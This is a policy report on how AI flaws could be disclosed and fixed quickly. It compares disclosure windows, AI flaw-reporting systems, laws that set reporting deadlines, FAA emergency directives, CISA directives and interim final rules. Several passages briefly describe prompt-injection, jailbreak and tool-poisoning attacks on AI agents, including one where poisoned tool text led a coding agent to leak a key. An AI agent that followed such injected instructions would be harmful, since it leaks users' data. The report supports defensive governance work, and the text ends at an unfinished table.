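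A shorter window reduces the harm only if the fix also comes sooner. With *m* at 60 days, there is a 61% chance that nobody else has found the flaw by day 30. If the finder publishes that day, before the maker has a fix, everyone learns about a flaw that attackers can still use.

### Where AI flaws fit the practice badly

Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw affects one product and the product's maker can reproduce it, fix it and say when the fix is ready. Jailbreaks and prompt injections often meet none of these conditions.

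A single attack may work on models from many developers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors. A researcher who wants to warn everyone has to fill in a separate form for each developer. The forms range from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on the one for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Only CERT's and Google's systems include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although the people who receive reports say they need to know this to set priorities. Many researchers did not know where to report flaws, and many jailbreaks end up on social media.

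The researchers propose FLARE-AI as a remedy. The reporter fills in one form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. Early questions ask whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously. The program then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can send to any number of developers, coordinators and public databases. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the 49 experts who advised on the design. Longpre and colleagues have tried prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the system gets flaws fixed sooner. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) favour a similar system in which organisations subscribe to topics, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with its Llama 3.3 model.

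In Project Zero's experience, sharing a report leads to leaks, so distributing one widely is risky. There is little reason to take that risk when only one maker is affected, but when twenty are, telling only one of them leaves most users undefended. A compromise would be to send all affected makers the mitigation and give the working attack only to those who need it to test a fix. Standards bodies could help, because they often know who implements their standards and could keep a list of security contacts.

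AI flaws are also probabilistic, so the same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found five that gave a lack of reproducibility as a reason to exclude some AI flaws. That rule is sensible for ordinary software but poor for AI, because attackers can keep trying. An attack that works once in 20 attempts on average has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts, and a 90% chance in 45. Reports should therefore give a success rate and the number of attempts, and makers should judge a fix by how far it lowers that rate.

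It is also unclear when a maker has fixed such a flaw, since a filter that stops the reported prompt may miss a rewording of it. OpenAI's policy excludes some problems because the company can't fix them directly, and Google says in its policy that a complete defence against jailbreaks may be infeasible. Silvanovich's team also had trouble telling when flaws in ordinary software were fixed, particularly in code that makers neither ship to users nor make public. She expects this to get harder as more makers try measures other than patches, such as temporarily switching off part of a program. Full X avoids the problem because the publication date no longer depends on whether the flaw is fixed. It is therefore a better model for AI than the old 90+30 rule, even though Project Zero did not design it for jailbreaks.

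Many companies also leave model behaviour out of their policies, or have no policy. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the companies had no public channel for reporting flaws and that only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Ten of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, but only 3 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted those. Google says it rejects jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session. That makes sense when a jailbreak makes a chatbot rude, but not when it gets the chatbot to help with a weapon.

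Firms that provide models, which matter most here, did better. Only 8% of them lacked a reporting channel, and some companies that exclude jailbreaks from their main programme accept them through another. The data end in August 2025, and policies were changing quickly. Still, a researcher who finds a flaw in a product with no reporting channel has nobody to notify, and may reasonably decide to publish at once. A certification scheme could prevent this by requiring makers to accept reports about model behaviour and answer them within a set number of days.

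### Reporting deadlines in law

Some makers must also report a flaw or an incident to a government, within a much shorter time. These reports are confidential, so a maker can meet the legal deadline while the disclosure window is still open.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties from 11 September 2026 | A vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting | Early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation |
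| California's SB 53, from 1 January 2026 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier AI model | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety incident involving a frontier AI model | 72 hours from determining that it occurred |

The European law is the most relevant to agents because it covers software products in general, including many of the programs that connect agents to their tools. Its 24-hour deadline starts when the maker learns that attackers are using the flaw, so a researcher's private demonstration does not trigger it. The two American laws apply only to developers of the most advanced models and mainly address catastrophic harm, so they would not cover most jailbreaks and injected emails.

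None of the three requires a company to tell a standards body. A government agency could therefore know within a day that attackers were exploiting an agent protocol, while the protocol's maintainers heard about it from the news. The maintainers of a certification scheme could make the same early warning a condition of certification.

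## Ordering immediate action, as aviation regulators do

A mitigation does little good if most users never apply it. Aviation regulators have an unusually quick way to make people act. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order that it sends directly to aircraft owners and operators and that takes effect on receipt. In four recent cases, the FAA issued such an order 1 to 29 days after the accident or incident that prompted it. How well the orders worked depended mostly on whether anyone had a good remedy yet, and had little to do with those delays.

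### How the procedure works

Before it issues any airworthiness directive, the FAA must find that a product has an unsafe condition and that the condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. The second finding lets it order action across a whole fleet after one aircraft fails. The FAA does not have to know the cause. In *Airworthiness Directive Process for Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information* (2006), an order about imported aircraft, it told its engineers that they did not need to fully understand the root cause and should err on the side of safety.

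The manufacturer does most of the engineering. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains that the company that holds a design approval must report the defects it learns of and develop a change to correct an unsafe condition. An FAA review board decides whether to require a correction. If it does, owners and operators must comply, and anyone who flies an aircraft that does not meet the directive violates federal regulations.

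The FAA can choose between three procedures, described in the FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*:

| Procedure | When the FAA uses it | When the public can comment |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule, then final rule | The standard process | Before the rule takes effect |
| Immediately adopted rule | Owners must finish the work in less than 60 days, which is too short for comments | After publication |
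| Emergency directive | Owners must act immediately | After the FAA publishes it, which it does later |

The two faster procedures require a finding of good cause to skip prior comment.

The FAA sends an emergency directive by fax, letter or other means to every known owner and operator of the affected US-registered aircraft. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives* explains that the directive binds only the people who receive it. To bind everyone else, the agency publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, normally within 30 days. The published text must be identical to the emergency version, so the FAA has to issue another directive to correct any mistake.

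### Four emergency directives

| Aircraft | Accident or incident | Directive | What operators had to do at once | What resolved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | 29 October 2018 | 7 November 2018 | Add a procedure to the flight manual | New software, under a 2020 directive |
| Boeing 737-9 | 5 January 2024 | 6 January 2024 | Stop flying until they had inspected the aircraft | Inspections and repairs, from late January |
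| MD-11 | 4 November 2025 | 8 November 2025 | Stop flying until they had inspected the aircraft | A replacement part, from May 2026 |
| Airbus A320 family | 30 October 2025 | 28 November 2025 | Replace or modify a flight-control computer | The same work |

A Lion Air 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea after a sensor sent false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing found that a false reading from just one sensor could make the flight-control system repeatedly push the nose down. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued its directive the next day, according to AIN's *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018).

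The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018) required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on what pilots should do if the system behaved this way. It did not change the software or stop the flights. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software reacted to another false reading, and regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. The FAA did not require new flight-control software until 2020, when *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the earlier directive.

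Nine days was quick, but issuing the same directive on the first day would probably not have prevented the second crash, because the directive left the hazard in place and relied on pilots to recognise it and respond correctly within moments. A standard for AI agents would have a similar weakness if its remedy for tool poisoning were to have users read each confirmation dialog more carefully. In Invariant Labs' test of Cursor, the dialog did not show the stolen key.

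A door plug, a panel that covers an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. A day later the FAA grounded aircraft with the same plug until operators had inspected them and made any needed repairs. The order covered about 171 aircraft, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Orders Grounding of Some MAX 9 Airplanes*.

The FAA could act within a day because an order to stop flying needs very little engineering, but it still had to decide what counted as an adequate inspection. Boeing's letter proposing a method was dated 8 January, two days after the order, and the aircraft did not start returning to service until late January. Until the FAA decided, operators had reason to disagree about what was enough. According to a company statement quoted by Flightradar24, Alaska Airlines had cleared 18 of its 65 aircraft to fly before the directive because their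 recent maintenance had included thorough inspections of the plugs.

The FAA treated an older model, the 737-900ER, more leniently, although its door plug had the same design. It recommended a visual check but did not require one, even though some operators had already found problems with the bolts, ch-aviation reported. The FAA therefore has some discretion over how far to extend an order.

The left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo plane came off during takeoff in Louisville, along with the pylon that attached it to the wing. The crash killed three pilots and 12 people on the ground. Michigan Public (2025) reported that UPS and FedEx had grounded their MD-11s before the FAA issued its order. The order covered 109 US aircraft, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025).

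Six days later, the FAA extended the order to the DC-10 and MD-10, whose engine mounts have a similar design, bringing the total to 167 aircraft. Few of the added aircraft were flying; ch-aviation counted seven active DC-10s in the United States. Extending the order therefore caused little disruption, and the agency did not have to wait for proof that the older models had the same fault.

The FAA did not know why the engine had come off. It called both orders interim, and neither included an approved inspection, so the aircraft could not fly until someone devised one, which took six months. In May 2026 the agency approved Boeing's procedure, which required airlines to replace a structural part first, and FedEx resumed flights, as FreightWaves' *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reported. By then UPS had retired its MD-11s, according to Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding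 After Boeing Review*.

The more serious delay came before the crash. Boeing had recommended detailed inspections of the engine mounts years earlier, but UPS never required them. Funk (2026) reported in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* that UPS told investigators Boeing had wrongly said a failed bearing would not endanger the flight. Officials from Boeing and the FAA admitted they had misunderstood the risk. The power to issue an order in four days did not help while everyone who could have asked for one thought the problem was minor.

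The case of the Airbus A320 family is the closest to a flaw in an AI agent, because the remedy for many of the aircraft was a software change. An A320 briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* links the incident to a JetBlue flight from Cancun to Newark. Airbus suspected a computer that controls surfaces on the wings and tail, and concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt its data, as ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* explains.

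On 28 November Airbus told airlines to replace or modify the computer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which oversees Airbus's designs, and the FAA both made this compulsory the same day. Airlines had to do the work before the next flight, although they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base. Of the 2,007 affected aircraft on the US register, about 550 had a configuration that might need the work. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of labour for each of these, costing $255 plus any parts.

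The work was quick because on newer aircraft it mostly meant undoing a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation. Engineers did not have to write and test new code, since the earlier version had already flown. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. Most of the 29 days went to diagnosing the problem, and turning the diagnosis into a legal order took less than a day.

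The order still needed correcting. Airbus had revised its instructions twice by the end of the next day. In July 2026, after two weeks of public consultation in April, EASA replaced its directive with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). The new text described the faulty computers more clearly and let airlines install other safe versions, whereas the original had accepted only one. An urgent order that names an exact version is easy to follow, but it goes out of date when the maker releases a better one.

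The FAA took much longer to publish the orders in the Federal Register than to issue them. It published the first MD-11 directive after six days, the 737 MAX directive after 29 and the A320 directive after 38. If the orders had become binding only on publication, aircraft could legally have kept flying until then.

### What makes the orders fast

In all four cases, one authority could act without a vote. The FAA has an internal review board, but manufacturers and airlines have no veto. Regulators also save time by relying on each other's work. In its 2006 order on imported aircraft, the FAA told its engineers to assume that the home country's regulator was right about an unsafe condition unless they had data suggesting otherwise. In the A320 case, the FAA largely adopted EASA's text. Regulators do not always move this quickly. The 2006 order set a target of acting on 70% of foreign notices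 within 45 working days, and for many of those the action was only to propose a rule.

The FAA also knows whom to tell, because aircraft owners have to register. It knows who must supply the remedy, even for an old design. For example, Boeing took over responsibility for the MD-11 from its designer, McDonnell Douglas, which no longer exists as a separate company. An inspector can check compliance by looking at a part number, a repair record or a page in a manual. That makes the order enforceable, but not necessarily effective. Airlines could easily prove that they had added the 737 MAX procedure to their manuals, but this didn't show that the procedure would work.

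For AI agents, how many of these conditions hold depends on how people get the model and the software around it:

| Condition | Agent on a developer's own servers | Agents that share a protocol such as MCP | Agent on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | The developer can change its own service | Maintainers control the text but not the clients | Nobody controls every copy |
| A register of users | Customer accounts | Partial: registries list servers, not everyone who connects to them | None |
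| A maker who supplies the remedy | The developer | Many makers, each responsible for its own software | The developer can release a new version but cannot install it |
| An action others can check | Some tests are possible from outside | Yes, for specific behaviour such as refusing a changed tool description | Only by inspecting each installation |

A standards body rarely needs to order changes to an agent that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can change it for everyone at once. The A320 case supports requiring developers to keep the previous version ready to use. That would not help if the older version had the same weakness, as it probably would with prompt injection.

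Immediate orders are hardest to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer may not know who has a copy, and other people may have modified the model and passed it on. A published order could bind the users in one country without most of them hearing about it, and anyone intending to misuse the model would ignore the order.

Even so, the aviation approach suits open-weight models in one respect. Airworthiness directives make the aircraft's operator responsible for complying, so the regulator does not have to go through the manufacturer to reach every aircraft. Similarly, a company that runs an agent on an open-weight model can disconnect the agent from outside tools or switch it to another model without the model developer's help. An emergency order for agents should therefore require an action that the operator can take that day.

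The remedy also has to be specific enough to check. An auditor can confirm that a company has disconnected a server, but no quick test can establish that an agent resists prompt injection in general. Because attackers adapt, evidence that an agent stopped last week's attack loses value faster than a record that an airline replaced a part.

Of the kinds of standard that apply to agents, a certification scheme comes closest to meeting these conditions. It has contact details for its certificate holders. Its contracts could let a small group issue an emergency notice that binds holders on receipt, and auditors could suspend the certificates of companies that ignore it. The scheme could publish the notice for everyone else and invite comments afterwards. The group's power should probably cover only simple, reversible steps, such as disconnecting a type of tool, because it is least likely to get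 those badly wrong.

A certification scheme may also have less reason to hesitate than the FAA. Grounding a fleet stops nearly all of its useful work, and the MD-11 grounding lasted six months. Disconnecting an agent from outside tools is often only an inconvenience, although a hospital or a payment system might need an exception. The A320 directives included a narrow exception of this kind for passenger-free flights to a repair base.

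### CISA's orders for software

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, already issues binding orders about software, but only to federal civilian agencies. These directives exclude national security systems and some military and intelligence systems (*BOD 26-04*, 2026). A private company has to follow one only if its contract with an agency requires it.

Emergency directives deal with a particular threat. In December 2020 CISA ordered agencies to disconnect affected versions of SolarWinds' Orion, a network-management program that attackers had secretly altered. The order resembled grounding an aircraft, because agencies had to stop using the program before they knew whether it was safe.

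CISA also issues binding operational directives, which set standing rules. The current one on patching is BOD 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026. An agency works out how quickly it must fix a flaw by asking four questions:

- Can people reach the vulnerable system from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list it started in 2021?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
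- Does the attack give total control of the system, as opposed to partial control?

If the answer to at least three of these questions is yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, gave this rule in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, and it matches the combinations listed in SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Agencies have 14 days, 60 days or until the next major upgrade to fix other flaws. CISA found that only 1% of agencies' vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days and that more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. Agencies can therefore concentrate on the few urgent flaws, which makes the three-day deadline more realistic.

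CISA answers three of the questions centrally, so each agency only has to determine whether its own system is exposed. According to Inside Privacy, an agency that takes a system off the internet may get more time to patch it, which gives agencies a reason to apply a quick stopgap. In the most serious cases, the agency must also check whether attackers broke in before it installed the patch. The same duty would be sensible for companies running agents, since fixing a client does nothing about the emails or keys it has already leaked.

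The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), points out that the directive does not address vulnerabilities that have no patch, and calls its deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Butera disagrees, saying that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because agencies could meet that deadline. Both could be right, since three days is much easier to meet when a tested patch is already available. MONAI Label had no such patch. The FAA avoids this problem by prohibiting flights until a remedy exists. The equivalent for software would be a default rule to disconnect a vulnerable program until its maker releases a fix.

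There is little evidence yet on how well agencies will comply, because they have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new deadlines. Under the previous directive, agencies had to report whether they had fixed the flaws in the catalogue but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek. Verizon's 2026 report, cited in Synack's *BOD 26-04 Makes Exploitability the Priority Signal*, found that organisations of many kinds fully fixed only 26% of catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to resolve one was 43 days. CISA cannot bind most of these organisations, so the figures do not measure federal compliance, but they suggest that putting a flaw on a public list is not enough to make most organisations fix it quickly.

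CISA's rules may reach some AI developers through FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP is making matching rules mandatory by the same date (FedRAMP, 2026), so a developer that sells a hosted agent to the government through it would presumably have to follow them.

But the directive would not cover many attacks on agents. It relies on the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, in which each entry has a CVE number and usually describes a flaw in a particular product. A flaw in one agent's client could get a number, but tool poisoning as a whole may have no single entry. Deadlines would then apply only to the affected products that someone had listed individually.

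The four questions could also understate the danger. Suppose the finance agent in Microsoft's example runs on a private network that nobody can reach from the internet. Suppose also that its software has a catalogued flaw, that attackers can automate the attack, and that a successful attack gives only partial control. Two answers are yes, so the company would not face the three-day deadline if it followed CISA's formula. Yet an outside provider can reach the agent by changing a tool's description. If that counted as exposure, three answers would be yes and the company would have three days.

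In SecurityWeek's report, Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust also criticizes the formula for measuring an attacker's control over the vulnerable component but not whether that component gives access to more powerful accounts. For an agent, those accounts may matter more than the machine it runs on. A standards body that adapted CISA's formula should therefore ask whether strangers can supply text that the agent reads, and what the agent has permission to do.

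## Issuing a binding rule first and taking comments afterwards

The FAA's emergency directives bind only the aircraft owners who receive them. To bind everyone, a US agency must issue a regulation, and it normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments first. In an emergency, it can instead issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented and may be revised afterwards. This can save months or years. But courts may strike the rule down if the agency has not documented the emergency, and agencies often fail to issue the final rule that should follow.

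### The ordinary process

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual process for making rules, known as notice and comment. An agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, lets anyone send written comments, considers them and publishes a final rule with its reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). The rule takes effect at least 30 days later. For a major rule, which typically has an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, another law makes the wait 60 days. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that 119 of the 462 major rules issued from January 2021 to January 2025 had effective dates inconsistent with the 60-day wait.

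The 1946 Act sets no minimum length for the comment period. If an agency allows 60 days for comments on a major rule, the process takes four months even if the agency writes the proposal and answers every comment overnight. It usually takes much longer. Seidenfeld (2024) writes that the process has lengthened since 1946, with long delays between proposal and adoption. Standards issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average.

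### Good cause

An agency may issue a rule without first proposing it and taking comments if it finds good cause, meaning that the ordinary procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must state the finding and its reasons in the rule. It can also find good cause to waive the 30-day wait between publication and effect, so the rule can bind people on the day it is published.

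Agencies often cite more than one of the three grounds, and the grounds overlap. For AI agents, they might apply like this:

| Ground | What it covers | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Impracticable | The agency could not do its job in time | Attackers are already using a new prompt injection against hospitals |
| Unnecessary | The change is minor or leaves the agency no choice | A rule cites the wrong section of a standard |
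| Contrary to the public interest | Giving notice would itself do harm | The proposal would have to describe an attack that nobody can yet block |

*Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, recommends a direct final rule when public comment is unnecessary. A direct final rule takes effect on a set date unless someone submits a significant adverse comment, in which case the agency withdraws it. This would suit a regulator that only wants to update the edition of a standard cited in its regulation, but not one adopting a disputed security requirement, because a single serious objection would send the agency back to the ordinary process.

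For the other two grounds, ACUS recommends an interim final rule. The agency should accept comments for at least 30 days, and in most cases 60. It should then publish a final rule that answers the significant comments and confirms, changes or withdraws the interim one.

Federal agencies fairly often issue rules without first publishing a proposal. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that they did this for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules from 2003 to 2010, citing good cause for 77% of those major rules and 61% of the others. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 116 major interim final rules issued without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them.

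These counts do not clearly support ACUS's 2024 statement that agencies were relying on good cause more often. The 116 rules were about 10% of all major rules, whereas interim final rules made up roughly 15% in the earlier period. The two counts are not quite comparable, since the newer one leaves out procurement rules and interim rules that followed a proposal. Agencies did issue many more major rules as interim or direct final rules during the pandemic, with 45 in 2020 compared with three to ten a year before that.

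### What courts accept as an emergency

In October 2011 the truck maker Navistar told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it would soon run out of the emission credits that allowed it to sell engines that exceeded a pollution limit. In January 2012 the EPA issued an interim final rule that let manufacturers keep selling such engines if they paid a penalty of $1,919 on each. Navistar's competitors, which had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to meet the limit, sued the EPA.

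The D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal rules, struck the rule down in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), four and a half months after it took effect. The court found no threat to safety, the environment or national security, and agreed with the competitors that the EPA had acted only "to rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices". The EPA also argued that the rule was temporary, but the court held that this alone could not justify skipping comments, because agencies could then skip them on interim rules for any plausible reason. So an agency could not use the exception to rescue a single AI developer that had missed a security deadline.

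The EPA replaced the rule three months later, this time after taking comments, and set higher penalties, as the D.C. Circuit (2013) recounted in a related case. According to Justia's *Daimler Trucks North America LLC, et al. v. EPA* (2013), the court vacated the replacement too, because the EPA had given too little notice of one of the changes.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lost a court challenge to its interim rules because it had not documented the emergency behind them. The FCC runs a fund that pays for captioned telephone calls for people with hearing loss. In January 2013, it feared that a surge in use would empty the fund, so it issued interim rules that restricted free phones and required makers to ship phones with captions turned off. *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2014) found the situation possibly worrying but "hardly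 a crisis". The FCC had not shown when the money would run out, whether that would happen before a comment period could end, or why it could not borrow or raise contributions in the meantime.

The FCC may have had a good case, but it said in its order only that funds might be insufficient, and the court refused to defer to it on whether it had good cause. The figures supporting its case came from one commissioner's partial dissent. He wrote that the fund had paid out $70 million of its $128 million in six months, and he expected obligations of $108 million to $159 million in the next six. At that rate the remaining $58 million would have lasted two or three months, which is hardly enough time for an ordinary rulemaking.

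The Supreme Court was more lenient in *Biden v. Missouri*. On 5 November 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued an interim final rule requiring COVID-19 vaccination for staff at facilities funded by Medicare and Medicaid, the government health insurance programmes. It cited the Delta variant, the coming winter and facilities where at least 35% of staff were unvaccinated. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report Biden v. Missouri* explains that in January 2022 the Court voted five to four to let the rule take effect, accepting the approach of winter as good cause. The majority did not count the two months HHS had spent preparing the rule against the department. In dissent, Justice Alito objected that the government had waited ten months after vaccines became widely available and that the Court had set no limit on when an agency may "regulate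 first and listen later".

Longer delays usually weaken an agency's claim that a rule was too urgent to wait for comments. The Congressional Research Service cites cases in which judges held that waiting six to eight months, or two years, contradicted such a claim. By contrast, the FAA won a case over safety rules it issued after seven fatal helicopter accidents in nine months.

By these standards, a regulator would probably have struggled to justify an interim rule on tool poisoning in April 2025, when Invariant Labs had only demonstrated the attack. Microsoft's reports of attacks on companies in June 2026 would have given the regulator a much better case if it then acted within weeks. It would also have needed to explain why voluntary stopgaps, such as disconnecting untrusted servers, were not enough. Threats to patients would probably persuade a court more easily than leaked invoices,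 since the justifications judges have accepted are mostly dangers to life and property and, less often, economic harm to a whole industry.

A regulator could also argue that the notice, like a public draft of a standard, would show attackers what to try. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, courts let the government impose price controls without notice because sellers would have withheld oil or raised prices before the controls began. Courts later rejected a similar claim that builders would rush to start gas projects, because construction takes long planning and the agency had no evidence that builders would or could rush. Copying a prompt is even quicker than changing a price, so the price-control cases seem the better comparison. A court would still want evidence, such as records of how fast attackers had used earlier disclosures, and the argument would fail once the attack was public.

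### OSHA's emergency standards

OSHA has a separate power, with a stricter test, to issue an emergency temporary standard that takes effect on publication. It must show that workers face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or new hazard and that the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard also serves as a proposal for a permanent one, which the law requires OSHA to issue within six months.

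OSHA has rarely used this power. Before the pandemic, it had issued nine emergency standards. Opponents challenged six of them, and courts upheld only one in full, according to the case brief *National Federation of Independent Business v. DOL, OSHA*.

In November 2021, on the same day as the HHS rule, OSHA issued an emergency standard that required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested weekly. It applied to roughly 84 million people, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor*. The Supreme Court blocked it by six votes to three in January 2022, and OSHA withdrew it less than two weeks later, according to the American Society of Safety Professionals' *OSHA Issues Emergency Temporary Standard on Vaccination and Testing* (2021, later updated).

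The two vaccine rules responded to the same emergency but differed mainly in their legal authority. The Court held that Congress had authorized HHS to protect patients in facilities it funds, but had authorized OSHA to regulate only workplace hazards, not public health in general. OnLabor's *How Not to Read the OSH Act* calls the OSHA ruling a flimsy reading that ignored the law's definitions. Whichever reading is right, an agency that tries to regulate AI agents under an old statute can lose in court even if everyone agrees that the attack is urgent.

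The six-month term caused a different problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022) records that OSHA also issued an emergency standard for health care workers on 21 June 2021. In late December, while infections were rising steeply, OSHA withdrew nearly all of that standard because it could not finish a permanent one in time. It abandoned work on the permanent standard in January 2025.

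The six-month term therefore stopped an emergency measure from becoming permanent through neglect, but it also ended the protection whether or not the danger had passed. OSHA typically takes seven years to produce a standard, so it cannot reliably produce a replacement in six months. The term is probably not the main reason OSHA seldom uses the power, since the grave danger test and the losses in court would discourage it anyway, but there are too few cases to separate these effects.

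A temporary rule seems most useful when it lasts somewhat longer than the body usually takes to revise its text. For a body that revises every six months, a nine-month term would leave some room for delay. If the permanent text usually takes two years, the same term would mostly produce gaps in protection, unless the body could renew the rule after publishing new evidence that the danger continued.

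### The European urgency procedure

An EU law can let the European Commission change the law's non-essential parts through delegated acts. Normally a delegated act takes effect only after the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have had a few months to object. Some laws, such as the 2011 regulation on food labelling, add an urgency procedure that lets the act take effect without delay, but the Commission must repeal it if Parliament or the Council objects. This resembles an interim final rule, except that Parliament and the Council review the act and the public has no formal right to have its comments answered.

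The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no urgency procedure. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that by another three. A faster procedure would not help much with attacks on agents, because the Commission can use delegated acts to change matters such as the list of high-risk uses and the documents that developers must keep, but not the Act's security requirements.

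EU law has another emergency route, for implementing acts, which set out how to apply a law. The Commission can adopt one immediately but must put it to a committee of member states within 14 days. The act normally lasts no more than six months. This route too is available only if the underlying law provides for it, and the AI Act does not. The Commission can adopt common specifications to replace missing or inadequate harmonised standards, but the committee has to consider them first.

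However, the Commission can act against a single developer. Since August 2026 it has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. This power might work for a dangerous jailbreak of one model, but not for tool poisoning, which affects client software from many makers.

### Interim rules that never become final

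Critics of interim final rules worry that they become permanent without the review that was supposed to follow. GAO's 2026 report gives them good evidence, since agencies had not followed 64 of the 116 major interim rules with a final rule. Thirty of the 116 implemented a loan programme that ended in 2021, so some of the 64 may no longer matter. But even if all 30 are among the 64, 34 of the other 86 still had no final rule.

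The American Action Forum reported higher figures in an earlier count, from 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, it found no final rule for 69% of the interim rules from the Obama administration and 82% of those from the first Trump administration. The second figure is higher partly because agencies had had less time to finish the newer rules.

The missing final rules matter because agencies often improve a rule when they reply to comments. In its 2012 study, GAO examined 123 major rules that agencies had issued without a proposal. The agencies asked for comments on 77 of these, but for 26 of the 77 they neither replied nor issued a follow-up rule. One of the 26 defined a pre-existing medical condition for health insurance and drew 4,627 comments. The newer report found that 49 of 52 final rules discussed the comments, so the usual failure is that the agency never issues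 a final rule.

Comments taken after a rule is in force may do little to change it. In the captioned telephone case, the FCC took comments and issued its final rules seven months after the interim ones. By then, companies and users had experience with phones that had captions turned off, and many of them opposed the requirement. One company presented data suggesting that the requirement did nothing to prevent misuse. The FCC kept the requirement for most users and predicted that complaints would fade. The court struck down the final rules as well, because the FCC had no evidence of the fraud it wanted to prevent.

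Some courts used to ask whether an agency had kept an open mind after issuing an interim rule. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). It treated the request for comments on an interim rule as equivalent to an ordinary proposal, and held that any procedural error was harmless. This gives an agency a reason to issue a final rule, which largely protects it from lawsuits over the lack of advance notice, although the incentive is weak if nobody is likely to sue.

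One of the three main proposals for making agencies finish the process is to require them to respond to comments. ACUS recommends that agencies answer all significant comments, but it cannot compel them to. In 2012, GAO asked the White House budget office to issue guidance encouraging replies, and that recommendation is still open.

An agency can also write a sunset clause into the rule itself. This takes little effort, but an agency inclined to neglect its interim rules may also leave out the clause.

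The third is automatic expiry by law. A bill in the 2023–24 Congress, the Regulatory Accountability Act, would have ended an interim final rule after 180 days unless the agency had begun the ordinary process. An agency could have met that condition by publishing a proposal on day 179 and then doing nothing. Requiring a final rule by the deadline would be harder to evade, but it would risk a gap like the one OSHA left in health care.

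For AI agents, it is probably better for the rule to expire unless the agency renews it, which it could do only once. To justify the renewal, the agency would have to publish its answers to the comments received so far. Attackers change their methods quickly, so a security rule that nobody has reviewed for two years is likely to be out of date.

### Who could issue such a rule for AI agents

As of December 2026, no US agency appears to have general power to write security rules for AI agents. NIST publishes voluntary guidance, and CISA's directives bind only federal civilian agencies. An agency would therefore have to use its power over some activity in which companies use or sell agents:

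| Body | Power it could use | Who would have to comply | Emergency route |
|---|---|---|---|
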